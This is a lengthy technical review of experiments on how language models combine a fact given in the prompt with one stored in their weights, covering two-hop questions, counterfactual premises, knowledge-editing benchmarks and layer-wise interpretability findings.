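With both facts in the prompt, a model can answer by matching text. It finds "Russ" in "Russ is married to Hay", then finds "Hay" in "Hay was born in Showing", and copies the city. It needs no stored facts about Russ, Hay or Showing.

Guo and colleagues built a model that works in almost exactly this way. It was a transformer with three layers, trained on chains of arbitrary symbols that changed their roles from one input to the next, so there were no facts to memorise. In terms of the Russ example, it learned to do the following:

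1. In the first layer, each name that completes a fact picks up a copy of the name before it. Hay now carries the label "Russ", and Showing carries the label "Hay".
2. In the second layer, the last position, which holds the question about Russ, finds the name labelled "Russ" and copies "Hay".
3. In the third layer, the same position finds the name labelled "Hay" and returns "Showing".

The model combined the two facts using attention alone. Skipping the feed-forward layers, which in a large model hold much of its factual knowledge, hardly changed accuracy.

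In a mixed case, a retrieval from the weights replaces one of these matches. None of the experiments in this section requires such a retrieval, including those in ImplicitHop, whose full title describes an evaluation of knowledge integration "across context and memory". One of its conditions uses both, but each fact is in both places, so the prompt alone contains everything the model needs.

A model that can do each of two steps alone may still fail to pass the result of the first to the second. For example, models often fail to combine two stored facts even though they can recall each one separately. So the fact that models can match text in the prompt and recall single facts doesn't show that they will find mixed questions easy, even though these take only one step of each kind.

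A model's scores with both facts in the prompt and with both facts in its weights therefore don't determine how it would score with one in each. Detkov and colleagues could test this mixed case by deleting one fact from the prompt in the two-fact chains from their third condition.

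## When the prompt supplies the first fact

Suppose a user writes "Nadia's favourite programming language is Scala" and then asks who created Nadia's favourite programming language. Only the prompt provides the first fact, and the model has to combine it with a fact stored in its weights during pretraining, that Martin Odersky created Scala. This should be the easier of the two mixed cases, because the prompt names the bridge entity, Scala. The closest experiments mostly support that, but none tests exactly this case, so the conclusion depends partly on an argument about what the model has to compute.

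### From two lookups to one

The answer to the question is creator(favourite language(Nadia)). When both facts are stored, the model must do the following before it writes a word:

1. Starting from Nadia, it retrieves Scala from its weights.
2. Starting from Scala, it retrieves Odersky from its weights.

When the prompt supplies the first fact, the work changes:

1. The model matches "Nadia's favourite programming language" in the question to the same words in the earlier sentence.
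2. It picks up the word that completes that sentence, "Scala".
3. It retrieves Scala's creator from its weights.

Only the last of these steps uses a stored fact. The others are text matching, which the large models in Detkov and colleagues' tests did without error on two-fact chains. What remains is close to the ordinary question "Who created Scala?" This suggests a rough estimate:

chance of a right answer ≈ chance of finding the right bridge entity × chance of recalling the second fact

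In the Nadia experiment, Llama 3 8B recalled about 65% of the real facts but correctly answered only about 20% of the two-hop questions from memory. If the prompt had named Nadia's language and the model had always retrieved it from there, its estimated accuracy on those questions would be about 65%. This estimate is optimistic because the model could still fail to connect the steps. Balesni and colleagues did not test this version.

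The experiment with Russ and Hay offers some indirect support, since the models did well when they could write Hay's name before answering. But they had two advantages over a model that must answer immediately. They could continue with "Hay was born in", which turns the second hop into a simple one-fact question, and they had been trained to do this on 450 other chains.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) reports a more direct test. The researchers fine-tuned models on new first facts, such as a changed country of citizenship. The models could state the new fact but still used the old country when answering two-hop questions. The researchers then replaced the model's internal state at the bridge entity with the state it has when it reads that entity's name in a neutral sentence. On 213 two-hop questions, this raised the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 from 21–28% to 54–55%. Inserting the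 old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. The model still missed almost half of the questions, but it could often use the second fact once the bridge entity had the form it takes when read from text, which a name in the prompt already has.

### The first test of a stored fact with a supplied one

The idea of combining the two kinds of fact goes back to *Leap-Of-Thought* (Talmor, Tafjord and colleagues, 2020), which tested whether a model could work out that whales have belly buttons. The prompt gave the rule that mammals have belly buttons, and the model had to know already that a whale is a mammal. The stored fact therefore comes first in the chain and the supplied fact second, the reverse of the Nadia question. The experiment is still relevant here because it has unusually good checks on whether the model used its stored fact.

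Talmor and colleagues trained RoBERTa to label statements as true or false. The model wrote no text, so if it combined facts, it had to do so without writing out the steps. Each example consisted of a statement to judge and a list of rules and facts in random order. The list included distractors, such as the fact that fish do not have belly buttons. The researchers generated 30,906 training examples from public databases of word meanings and everyday knowledge. They left out the facts about which animals are mammals or fish in half of the examples, so that the model had to supply these itself. Without this step, it learned to answer "false" whenever such a fact was missing.

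The 1,289 test examples used subjects and objects that did not appear in training, and half of the statements were true:

| Facts in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| neither the rule nor the link from whale to mammal | 65.2% |
| the rule only | 88.8% |
| both | 99.7% |

The first row is above 50% because the model already knew some of the answers. Adding the supplied rule to stored knowledge raised the score from 65.2% to 88.8%.

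To check that the model used its stored facts, Talmor and colleagues asked it about them separately, such as whether a whale is a mammal and whether it is a fish. When the model had both facts right, it judged 99.7% of the full statements correctly. When it had both wrong, it judged only 13% correctly, below the 50% expected from guessing. We would expect this if the model was using its beliefs consistently, because a model that has stored that a whale is a fish will apply the rule about fish and reach the wrong answer. In the 17% of cases where the model had a fact wrong, the researchers added the correct facts to the prompt, and overall accuracy rose to 98.3%.

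The model might also have learned during pretraining whether whales have belly buttons. To rule this out, the researchers made up properties, such as being a "group-1", and wrote rules about which things have them. Without the rules, the model could do no better than 50%. With them, it scored 76.9% overall, 95% when the relevant information in its weights was all correct and 7.1% when it was all wrong. This is strong evidence that its answers depended on the stored facts.

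Some of this ability seems to appear without training on examples that combine the two kinds of fact. Talmor and colleagues trained another copy of RoBERTa on two separate tasks: yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, and puzzles with all the rules in the prompt. On the whale-type test, adding the rule to the prompt raised this copy's accuracy from 65.4% to 79.1%.

The task is easier than the Nadia question in one respect, though. The statement and the rule already contain the words "whale", "mammal" and "belly button", so the model only has to judge whether a whale is a mammal. The Nadia question requires it to produce the name Odersky, which isn't in the prompt.

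### One retrieved sentence and a fact in the weights

*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to teach new facts to compressed models, in which each weight is rounded to one of sixteen values. The method shifts the weights so slightly that each one still rounds to the same value. One test follows the same order as the Nadia question and uses recently approved medicines that were new to the models. The question gives an illness and asks for the active ingredient of the drug that treats it, so the drug is the bridge entity.

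Liu and colleagues compared two ways of supplying the information. In the first, a keyword search fetched three sentences from a collection, and the model had to find both facts among them. It answered 86% of the questions, but only 68% when the collection also held 200,000 unrelated paragraphs. In the second, the model had already learned the facts and received a single retrieved sentence, and it answered 96%. The researchers explain that the sentence provides the key for the first hop and the weights provide the second.

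The comparison with 68% says little about how well models combine facts, because a model cannot combine a sentence that the search failed to find. The 96% is also hard to interpret. The model had learned both facts, not only the second, so we need to know how much the retrieved sentence added. That depends on the training text, of which there were two versions:

| Training text | Questions answered from memory alone | Could one sentence contain the whole answer? |
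|---|---|---|
| first version | 7–16% | yes, since 324 of 432 sentences named both the illness and the ingredient |
| rebuilt version | 81–95%, counting only questions where the model knew both facts | no |

It is unclear from the passage reporting the 96% which version the test used. The model could often have copied the ingredient from the retrieved sentence in the first version, and it could answer most of the questions in the rebuilt version without any retrieved sentence. The 96% therefore does not show, for either version, that the model took one fact from the prompt and the other from its weights.

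The first version illustrates why a supplied first fact might help. Models trained on it could name a drug's ingredient 97–100% of the time, but could name the drug for a given illness only 4–8% of the time. The training text always put the drug or the ingredient before the illness, and models often fail to reverse a fact they have learned. A sentence connecting the illness to the drug would supply the fact the models usually fail to recall. The rough estimate above then predicts a score just under 97–100%, which fits the observed 96%, but copying would also explain that score.

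In the rebuilt version, Liu and colleagues wrote the two facts about each drug in separate sentences, never stated the combination, and taught each link in both directions. Models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters then composed 81%, 95% and 90% of the pairs for which they had learned both facts. They composed only 34–53% of comparable pairs from pretraining, which linked a person to a country and the country to its capital. The drug results conflict with the complete failure on Russ and Hay, and they weaken the case that models cannot silently combine new facts they learned separately. Teaching both directions may partly explain the difference, but Liu and colleagues did not isolate the cause.

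### Replacing a description with a name

An informal test in September 2026 shows how much naming an entity can help a recent model. A researcher asked two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, which element's atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. A capital city's airport is named after the inventor. The longest version of the question identified that capital as the last one downstream on the longest river through Einstein's birth city. Shorter versions replaced more and more of this description with a name. The models had to answer immediately, and OpenAI's service reported no reasoning tokens.

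| Where the description starts | Steps to the element | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | 6 | 20% (4 of 20) | 0% (0 of 20) |
| Ulm | 5 | 62% (31 of 50) | 4% (2 of 50) |
| the Danube | 4 | 70% (35 of 50) | 0% (0 of 50) |
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% (20 of 20) | 30% (6 of 20) |

Going from the capital to its airport's namesake counts as one step. Astra improved with each replacement, although the difference between the Ulm and Danube versions could easily be chance. Naming Ulm tripled Astra's accuracy, even though Einstein's birthplace is well known. Sol wasn't reliable on any version and clearly improved only when the question named Belgrade.

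These are repeated attempts at a single question, so they measure how consistently each model answers it, not how well either would do on similar questions. The effect also varies between questions. On a question about the grain used to make sake, Astra still answered correctly 20 times out of 20 when the researcher replaced "sake" with a longer description that relied on Japan's flag. The researcher also chose the seven published examples from a set of 24 because they seemed especially instructive.

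Replacing "the birth city of Albert Einstein" with "Ulm" shortens the chain by one step, but it doesn't state a fact about Einstein. In a mixed case, the prompt would say "Einstein was born in Ulm" and the question would still ask about Einstein's birth city, so the model would have to connect the two. Astra presumably also had Einstein's birthplace stored in its weights, so the shorter question removed a retrieval rather than supplying missing information. The test supports the idea that fewer retrievals make a question easier, but it doesn't show how well Astra would use a first fact that it could get only from the prompt.

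### What a clean test would need

No published experiment appears to test exactly this case with good controls. Such an experiment would have to supply only the first fact in the prompt, leave only the second in the weights, and require an immediate answer. Talmor and colleagues supplied the second fact instead. The models that Liu and colleagues tested had learned both facts. Detkov and colleagues supplied either every fact in a chain or none of them.

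A related benchmark, *Keep It InMind* (2026), covers an everyday version of the problem. A user mentions owning a cat and, weeks later, asks an AI assistant whether lilies would make a good centrepiece. A good answer combines the user's remark with the fact, stored in the model's weights, that many lilies are toxic to cats. But the benchmark tests assistants' memory systems, and it deliberately uses questions that have little in common with the earlier remark. An assistant could fail because its memory system didn't add the remark to the prompt, even if the model would have combined the two facts easily.

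A clean test would be easy to build with a first fact about an invented person, because the model can't have memorised the combined answer and can't copy it from the prompt. For example, the prompt could link a fictional Nadia to the programming language Scala and ask who created that language. But if Scala is the only language in the prompt, the model can name its creator while ignoring Nadia.

The prompt should therefore list invented people in random order, each with a different favourite language (eleven people, for example). The researchers would also ask the model directly who created each language, again without allowing written reasoning. If the model could name 80 of 100 creators, and then correctly answered 76 of the 80 matching questions about who created an invented person's favourite language, having to find the language in the prompt first would have reduced its correct answers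 by only 5%.

### When the second fact is hard to recall

Supplying the first fact does not help a model that lacks the second. For example, a prompt saying that Nadia likes Scala does not help a model name the creator of the language she likes if its weights do not store who created Scala. Talmor and colleagues saw a much smaller benefit when the stored facts were less common. In one task, the prompt gave the number of members in a group such as the Beatles and named some of them, and the model had to judge whether another person belonged to the group. When some members were missing from the prompt, the supplied facts raised accuracy only from 64% to 73%. The researchers point out that many of the facts needed were obscure and that the model may never have learned them.

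A model may have a fact stored in its weights but fail to retrieve it when the request takes an unfamiliar form. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) compared two models trained identically on a set of facts, one of which had earlier been trained to answer several forms of request. Neither had been trained on requests in the form of a list. When tested on such requests, the model with the earlier training retrieved 97.7% of the facts and the other retrieved none. Longer training on the facts did not fix this. So a model that can answer "Who created Scala?" might still fail to retrieve the creator when the question refers to Scala only as Nadia's favourite language. For this reason, the single-fact check in a clean test needs more than one wording.

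The text that comes with a supplied fact can also interfere with the model's recall of a stored one. Liu and colleagues taught a 4-billion-parameter model 2,000 obscure facts, and it answered 90% of simple questions about them without extra text in the prompt. When a keyword search added one passage, often the wrong one, accuracy fell to 85%. With five passages it rose to 92%, probably because the right one was more often among them. These questions required only one fact, but pasting in a long document to supply the first fact could likewise make the second harder for the model to recall.

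## When the prompt supplies the second fact

It is tempting to treat the two mixed cases as interchangeable, because in both the model takes one fact from the prompt and the other from its weights. But a supplied second fact poses problems that a supplied first fact does not. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *LLMs Struggle to Perform Counterfactual Reasoning with Parametric Knowledge*, give the example "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" The first fact, that the tower is in Paris, is stored. The prompt supplies the second, that Paris is in Italy. To get the answer by chaining the two, the model must do the following:

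1. Starting from the Eiffel Tower, it retrieves Paris from its weights.
2. It finds the statement about Paris in the prompt.
3. It answers with the country given there, Italy, even though its weights hold France.

A model can match the question about Nadia to the supplied fact because both name her. The question about the Eiffel Tower and the premise about Paris share no name, so the model must recall which city the tower is in before it can tell that this premise is more relevant than one about Munich.

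A search tool has the same problem. A keyword search for "Eiffel Tower country" is unlikely to return a sentence that mentions only Paris and Italy. The user or the model first has to recall that the tower is in Paris, then search for Paris.

### Copying and how to detect it

The Eiffel Tower question, unlike the Nadia question, has its answer in the prompt. A model whose training data never mentioned the tower can answer correctly by repeating the only country named in the prompt.

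Decoys make copying harder here too. If the prompt places Munich in Portugal, Paris in Italy and Kraków in Greece, a model that picks one of these countries at random will be right only a third of the time.

It also helps to ask questions that the premise does not affect. If Munich were in Portugal, the Eiffel Tower would still be in France. Three ways of answering then give different results:

| How the model answers | Premise: Paris is in Italy (correct answer: Italy) | Premise: Munich is in Portugal (correct answer: France) |
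|---|---|---|
| repeats the country in the prompt | right | wrong |
| ignores the prompt | wrong | right |
| recalls the tower's city and checks the premise against it | right | right |

Some popular benchmarks contain no questions like those in the last column. Singh (2026), in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, examined three that give a model a changed fact and then a question about something the change affects. Singh's system could repeat the new fact, reason about it or ignore it, and Singh tried all three options on 1,689 questions. Ignoring the new fact was never the only option that worked. A fixed rule that always used the new fact scored 79%, the same as choosing the best option for each question, so a model would score no worse on these benchmarks by treating every premise as relevant. When Singh removed the relevant fact from the system's memory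 for half of the questions, ignoring what remained became the only right option for 52 of them.

Checking the intermediate steps can also reveal correct answers that the model reached in the wrong way. *CofCA*, a benchmark of multi-hop questions about altered facts, checks GPT-4's steps and finds that many of its correct final answers followed wrong intermediate steps. GPT-4's score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, fell from 82.3 on ordinary Wikipedia-based questions to 62.8 on the altered ones.

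### A small transformer that applies every premise

Yamin and colleagues included questions with irrelevant premises in an experiment on small transformers. They trained the models on an artificial network of entities and relations until the models answered more than 99% of two-hop questions correctly from memory. These models could therefore already compose stored facts silently. The researchers then fine-tuned them on questions that came with a premise changing one fact. The examples below translate the three groups of questions into everyday terms:

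| What the premise changes | Example | What the model needs from its weights |
|---|---|---|
| the first fact | "If the Eiffel Tower were in Rome, in which country would it stand?" | Rome's country |
| the second fact | "If Paris were in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" | the tower's city |
| neither fact | "If Munich were in Portugal, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" | the tower's city and that city's country |

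The fine-tuning data contained the three groups in equal numbers. The models soon did well when the premise changed either of the two facts, but they continued to do poorly when it changed neither. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the shortcut of applying the premise whether or not it was relevant. With equal groups, a model that always does this can get two-thirds of the questions right. The shortcut appeared at every learning rate they tried.

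This doesn't establish which order is easier. The researchers mostly report the first-fact and second-fact groups together, and when they discuss the groups separately, they seem to name the second-fact group twice.

The pattern suggests where the models went wrong. A model can recognise a premise about the first fact from the wording, because both the premise and the question name the Eiffel Tower. If the premise names some other entity, the model needs the tower's city to tell whether the premise is relevant. A model that skipped this step and copied the last entity in the premise would answer correctly when the premise was about Paris but not when it was about Munich. This would produce the observed results, but Yamin and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

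They did rule out two simpler explanations, that the models had forgotten the stored facts in general and that the new question format confused them. When they fine-tuned a model only on questions with irrelevant premises, it answered almost all of them correctly. That task is much easier, however, because a model can learn to ignore every premise and doesn't have to learn when to use one, which was the difficult part.

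The researchers fixed the problem by adding questions with premises to pretraining, for 20% of the facts in the network. The models then did well on all three groups. They learned faster when a special token marked the added examples, but they also did well without it. Adding the questions slowed the learning of ordinary facts, perhaps because the two kinds of training example pulled the weights in different directions.

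Large models may already have been trained on similar examples, since ordinary pretraining text contains fiction and hypothetical arguments. The experiment therefore shows that fine-tuning can teach a model to copy, but not that large models copy by default.

### Adding to memory and contradicting it

Yamin and colleagues also tested large models, mainly GPT-4o, on yes-or-no questions about causes, where guessing would score 50%. In each prompt, they asked the model to assume that one event causes another, then asked whether some event causes a further one. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 160 examples with written explanations.

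| Relation of the premise to stored knowledge | Example | Without fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| confirms it | Rain causes flooding. Does rain cause damage to infrastructure? | 85% to over 95% | nearly 100% |
| adds to it | Rain makes Timmy eat vegetables. Does rain improve Timmy's health? | 60–75% | 85% |
| contradicts it | Rain makes deserts expand. Does rain promote cactus growth? | near 50% | 75% |
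| has nothing to do with the question | Fatty food causes heart attacks. Does rain lead to flooding? | 65–75% | 90% |

These figures are approximate. The 60–75% comes from the revised version of the paper, *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning*. The original reported about 80% for GPT-4o on those questions when the model reasoned in writing.

The researchers' formal description puts the supplied fact second, but their examples put it first. In the question about Timmy, the prompt supplies the fact that rain makes him eat vegetables, and the fact that vegetables are healthy must come from the model's weights. The scores are therefore evidence about the effect of contradicting a model's stored knowledge, not the effect of supplying the second fact.

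When the prompt contradicted what GPT-4o had learned, the model performed near chance even when it wrote out its reasoning, and its answers alternated between the prompt's fact and the learned one. Writing out the steps can let a model combine facts that it fails to combine silently, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will use the fact in the prompt. In *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, Feng, Chen and colleagues likewise describe how an updated fact can fail to override the stored one, and how the conflict then leads to faulty reasoning.

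Some of the errors may come from the questions themselves. The prompt for immediate answers included the instruction "Feel free to extrapolate beyond the given context", which may have led the model to fall back on stored knowledge. It is also debatable whether a rain that expands deserts "promotes cactus growth", so a model could reasonably reject that conclusion.

Fine-tuning made GPT-4o better at ignoring irrelevant premises but made the smaller Llama 3.1 8B worse at it. Llama's decline resembles the small transformers' shortcut.

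### Comparing the two orders

A benchmark called RippleEdits separates the two orders much more clearly. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built it to test knowledge editing, which means changing a fact that a model holds without retraining the whole model. They wanted to know whether a change to one fact carries over to others that depend on it. One of their examples gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. Two of the six kinds of test ask the model to chain this new fact with an old one:

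- Compositionality I puts the new fact first. The model must give the profession of Prince's sibling, so it goes from Prince to Carminowe and then recalls Carminowe's profession.
- Compositionality II puts the new fact second. The model must name a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, so it recalls that Prince founded the label and then uses the new fact about him.

The researchers compared methods that change the weights with a simple alternative, in-context editing, which puts the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that". They used three sets of facts: facts recently added to Wikidata, false facts about randomly chosen, mostly obscure entities, and false facts about popular entities.

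| Model and method | Facts | New fact first | New fact second |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, new fact in the prompt | recently added | 100% | 91.3% |
| GPT-3, new fact in the prompt | false, random entities | 83.3% | 89.7% |
| GPT-3, new fact in the prompt | false, popular entities | 86.1% | 65.6% |
| GPT-2, weights edited with ROME | average of all three sets | 37.9% | 37.7% |
| GPT-2, weights edited with MEMIT | average of all three sets | 35.3% | 39.1% |
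| GPT-2, weights edited with MEND | average of all three sets | 17.0% | 13.6% |

GPT-3 has over 100 times as many parameters as this version of GPT-2, so the gap between the top and bottom halves of the table overstates the advantage of putting the fact in the prompt. When both methods were tested on the same model, in-context editing beat ROME by 29 percentage points on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and by more than 10 on GPT-NeoX, averaged over all six kinds of test. These models are all several years old, so the results are mostly of historical interest.

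The comparison between the two right-hand columns is more useful. Averaged over the three sets, GPT-3 scored about 90% with the new fact first and 82% with it second. It did worse in the second order even though the correct answer was always the new entity, which the prompt had just named. There were no decoys, and a response of up to 20 tokens counted as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in it. A model that only repeated "Nicholas Carminowe" would have scored 100%. Copying may account for some of GPT-3's correct answers, so its ability to compose facts in this order could be lower than 82%.

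Cohen and colleagues also looked at 200 failures for each of several models, across all the kinds of test. When LLaMA had the new fact in its prompt, 71% of its failures were responses such as "unknown", and only 11% were the original answer from memory. The wording "Imagine that" may have made the original answer less common, because a premise introduced that way need not be true.

In August 2026, Singh ran a new comparison on RippleEdits, using the same 100 edits for every method. Supplying the new fact in the prompt, which Singh calls retrieval-augmented generation, scored highest overall, but it reached only 0.40 out of 1 on GPT-J and 0.44 on Qwen 2.5 7B. WISE, which stores changes in a separate set of weights, came second on GPT-J with 0.34, and Singh's own method came second on Qwen with 0.29.

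These totals combine two abilities. Propagation means getting the consequences of a new fact right, and preservation means leaving unrelated facts about the same entity alone:

| Model | Method | Propagation | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | no new fact | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| GPT-J | new fact in the prompt | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| GPT-J | WISE | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | no new fact | 0.04 | 0.37 |
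| Qwen 2.5 7B | new fact in the prompt | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | WISE | 0.05 | 0.33 |

On GPT-J, WISE was slightly better at propagation but did worse overall because it damaged other facts. Singh does not give separate results for the two orders.

The totals are low partly because these models don't know some of the facts the questions require. Before any edit, GPT-J correctly answered only 17% of the preservation questions, which require no new fact, and Qwen answered 37%. Cohen and colleagues had avoided this problem by testing each model only on questions it could answer before the edit. A total of 0.40 or 0.44 therefore doesn't measure how often a model combines a supplied fact with one it knows.

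### Telling the failures apart

Suppose a model answers "France" when the prompt places Paris in Italy. It may not know which city the Eiffel Tower is in. It may know the city but fail to connect it to the premise. Or it may see that the premise applies and still prefer what it learned in training. Simpler questions can help distinguish these causes:

| Cause of the failure | How to detect it |
|---|---|
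| The model can't recall the first fact | It cannot name the Eiffel Tower's city when asked directly |
| The model doesn't see that the supplied fact is relevant | It names the city, and it accepts that Paris would be in Italy, but it still gets the full question wrong |
| The model prefers its memory to the prompt | Asked only "If Paris were in Italy, in which country would Paris be?", it answers "France" |

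The middle row is the least certain. "The Eiffel Tower is in France" is a common statement, so a model may have memorised it whole. It could then accept the premise about Paris and still answer "France" without using Paris as an intermediate step. That would be partly a failure to connect the premise to the question and partly a conflict with the memorised statement.

A cleaner test would supply facts that don't conflict with anything the model has memorised. For example, the prompt could assign invented code words to eleven cities, in random order, and ask for the code word of the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. The model can't have memorised the answer and is unlikely to copy the right code word by chance. Suppose it can name the city for 90 out of 100 landmarks, and gives the right code word for 72 of those 90. It then combines the two facts 80% of the time when it knows the first,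 and the 18 failures can't be due to a memorised answer overriding the prompt.

In Talmor and colleagues' test with invented properties, the prompt supplied the second fact, and the results are good evidence that models can use it. But the researchers had trained their model for the task, and it only had to judge statements as true or false.

The software around a model can also prevent it from combining the two sources. Singh built a program that answered multi-hop questions one step at a time and looked up each step among the changed facts. Most of the questions involved only one changed fact, so at least one step had to come from the model's own knowledge. The program gave up whenever a lookup found nothing, and it got 5% of the questions right, compared with 22.5% when the model was asked the whole question at once. When Singh let the program use the model's memory for missing steps,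 its accuracy rose to 47.5%. The facts and the model had not changed, so the earlier failures came from how the program combined the two sources.

### Why a missing fact should meet less conflict

Tests with false premises are harder for a model than cases where the prompt supplies a fact that a developer has filtered out of the training data. A prompt that says Paris is in Italy has to compete with what the model learned from countless documents that place it in France. If a developer had removed every document that located Paris in a country, the model would have no stored answer to conflict with the prompt. Thorough filtering would also remove statements that the Eiffel Tower is in France, so the model could not have memorised the combined answer either.

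The available results fit this reasoning. Yamin and colleagues found that models without fine-tuning scored 60–75% when a premise added to what they knew, but close to chance when the premise contradicted what they knew. In RippleEdits, when the new fact was the second of the two, GPT-3 scored 91% on recently added facts and 66% on false facts about popular entities.

The comparison within RippleEdits is imperfect because a fact can be new to Wikidata without being new to the model, and because the sets contain different kinds of relation. GPT-3 scored 90% on false facts about random entities, nearly as high as on the recent facts. So falsehood alone may not be much of an obstacle, and the difficulty may depend on how strongly the model's weights encode the fact being contradicted. The weights are unlikely to strongly encode the sibling of someone who rarely appears in the training data.

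A model that lacks a fact may still have an expectation about it, though. Yamin and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o probably has a weak expectation that rain doesn't make children eat vegetables, so even the added premise would mildly contradict it. Similarly, a model that had never read which country Lugano is in might assume from the name that it is in Italy. It could then resist a prompt that correctly places the city in Switzerland, though probably less than if it had read the wrong answer thousands of times.

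Filtering also leaves the other two causes of failure in place. Even with no stored country for Paris, the model must recall that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and recognise that a sentence about Paris answers the question. A user who knows the connection can avoid both problems by adding "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", so that the prompt supplies both facts.

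## Why a fact in the prompt is easier to use than a stored one

Every word in a prompt enters a model at the bottom layer, so if the prompt includes "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", the model can apply all of its layers to "Paris". If the model has to recall Paris without writing it out, it does so at an intermediate layer, and only the layers after that can use it. Those later layers often can't look up a stored fact about Paris, and several experiments suggest why.

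### Two lookups in one upward pass

To answer "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" from memory, a model has to do roughly the following in a single pass:

1. In the lower layers, at the words "Russ's spouse", it retrieves Hay.
2. In the middle layers, attention carries Hay to the last position in the prompt.
3. In the upper layers, it retrieves Hay's birthplace, Showing.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, found this order in six models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia families. One of their questions was "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. To find out what a vector inside a model represented, they copied it into a separate prompt of short descriptions of countries, people and companies, and let the model write the next description. If the model described Lennon, they counted the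 vector as representing him.

Biran and colleagues could read the bridge entity at the end of "Imagine" in 41–78% of cases, mostly in the lower layers. The answer appeared in higher layers, at the last position in the prompt. When Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, answered correctly, the bridge entity first appeared at about layer 9 on average and the answer at about layer 14. When the model had both facts stored but answered incorrectly, the bridge entity first appeared at about layer 12. Biran and colleagues suggested that the bridge entity sometimes appears too late, when the remaining layers no longer hold the fact the model needs.

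Back-patching tests this idea by copying a vector from a higher layer back into a lower one, at the same position, and letting the model continue from there. This gives the model more layers for the second lookup. It corrected 32–66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the position. This measure is lenient, because a question counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has almost 500 pairs. The evidence on timing is also mixed, because in two of the six models the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier on failed questions than on successful ones.

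*Layer-Order Inversion* applied the same reading technique to longer chains and challenged the idea that models work through a chain in order. On four-hop questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the final answer was readable at the last position from layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge entity was readable at the starting entity only from layer 5.6. A model that strictly followed the chain could not have the answer first. The paper proposes that the lower layers recall many related things at once, including likely answers, and that attention in the upper layers selects one.

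This affects two-hop questions less, since they showed no inversion. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity appeared at layer 4.6 and the answer at layer 10.1. Also, the model doesn't necessarily use a name just because it can be read from its activity. Disturbing Llama 3's early activity at the last position, where the answer had appeared so soon, had a much weaker effect than disturbing the starting entity.

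The order Biran and colleagues described explains two-hop questions reasonably well, but a shortage of remaining layers can't fully explain the failures. Filler tokens, for example, add positions but no layers, yet they raise accuracy on stored facts.

### The bridge entity as output and as input

Balesni and colleagues proposed another cause. When a model learns "Russ is married to Hay", it learns to form an internal state that makes "Hay" the likely next word, whereas learning "Hay was born in Showing" teaches it what to predict after reading "Hay". Nothing in this training forces the state that produces "Hay" to resemble the state that follows reading it. But to answer a silent two-hop question, the model has to look up Hay's birthplace from the state it formed to produce his name.

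Balesni and colleagues tried two repairs on Llama 3 8B, and both failed. In one, meant to put the facts in the right order, they trained only layers 0–12 on the first facts and only layers 12–24 on the second facts, then trained all layers on two-hop questions, and went through this sequence twice. Silent answers to the held-out questions remained close to chance, though the staged training also made the model worse at recalling single facts, which weakens the test a little. They also argue that layer order is not the only cause, because if facts were spread evenly through the layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order by luck, and accuracy should be around 50%.

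The other repair was an extra training objective that rewarded the model for representing Hay at layer 10 when it read "Russ's spouse". One version compared the model's internal state with the input vector for the word "Hay", and another checked whether the state would lead the model to output "Hay". The model learned to represent the bridge entity for chains whose two-hop questions were in the training data, but not for the held-out chains used for testing. We therefore can't tell from the repair's failure whether a correct bridge entity would have been enough.

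*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* provides better evidence for the mismatch. After fine-tuning on a new first fact, models often answered the two-hop question with the bridge entity itself. For example, one model had learned that a band, The Fireballs, came from England. When asked for the head of state of the band's home country, it answered "England". These mistakes made up 25–56% of the errors, and are what we would expect if the models had learned only to output the new fact.

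The author then trained models to represent the bridge entity in different ways, keeping everything else the same. Three models answered 62–71% of the two-hop questions when the representation was a state copied from the model as it processed the entity's name in a neutral sentence, but only 22–23% when it was the vector that makes a model output the name.

The same method worked on questions about invented people, such as Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, and the real things they like. Llama 3 8B answered 17% of these questions correctly after ordinary fine-tuning and at most 22% with either of Balesni and colleagues' extra objectives. It answered 49% correctly when trained to represent the bridge entity as it would after reading the entity's name.

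### Facts that had served as a second step

A well-formed bridge entity doesn't help if the upper layers don't hold the next fact. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in an 8-layer transformer trained from scratch. Its artificial world had 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, or 40,000 facts. The model trained on every fact individually and on 273,600 two-hop questions, which used only 95% of the facts. We call that 95% the practised facts and the other 5%, which the model saw only individually, the unpractised facts.

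The researchers tested new two-hop questions in four groups:

| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy after long training |
|---|---|---|
| practised | practised | 100% |
| unpractised | practised | over 80% |
| practised | unpractised | close to 0% |
| unpractised | unpractised | close to 0% |

The model knew each individual fact, but it could chain two of them only if the second had already been used as a second step in training. If the first fact had not been used as a first step, the model mostly just took longer to learn.

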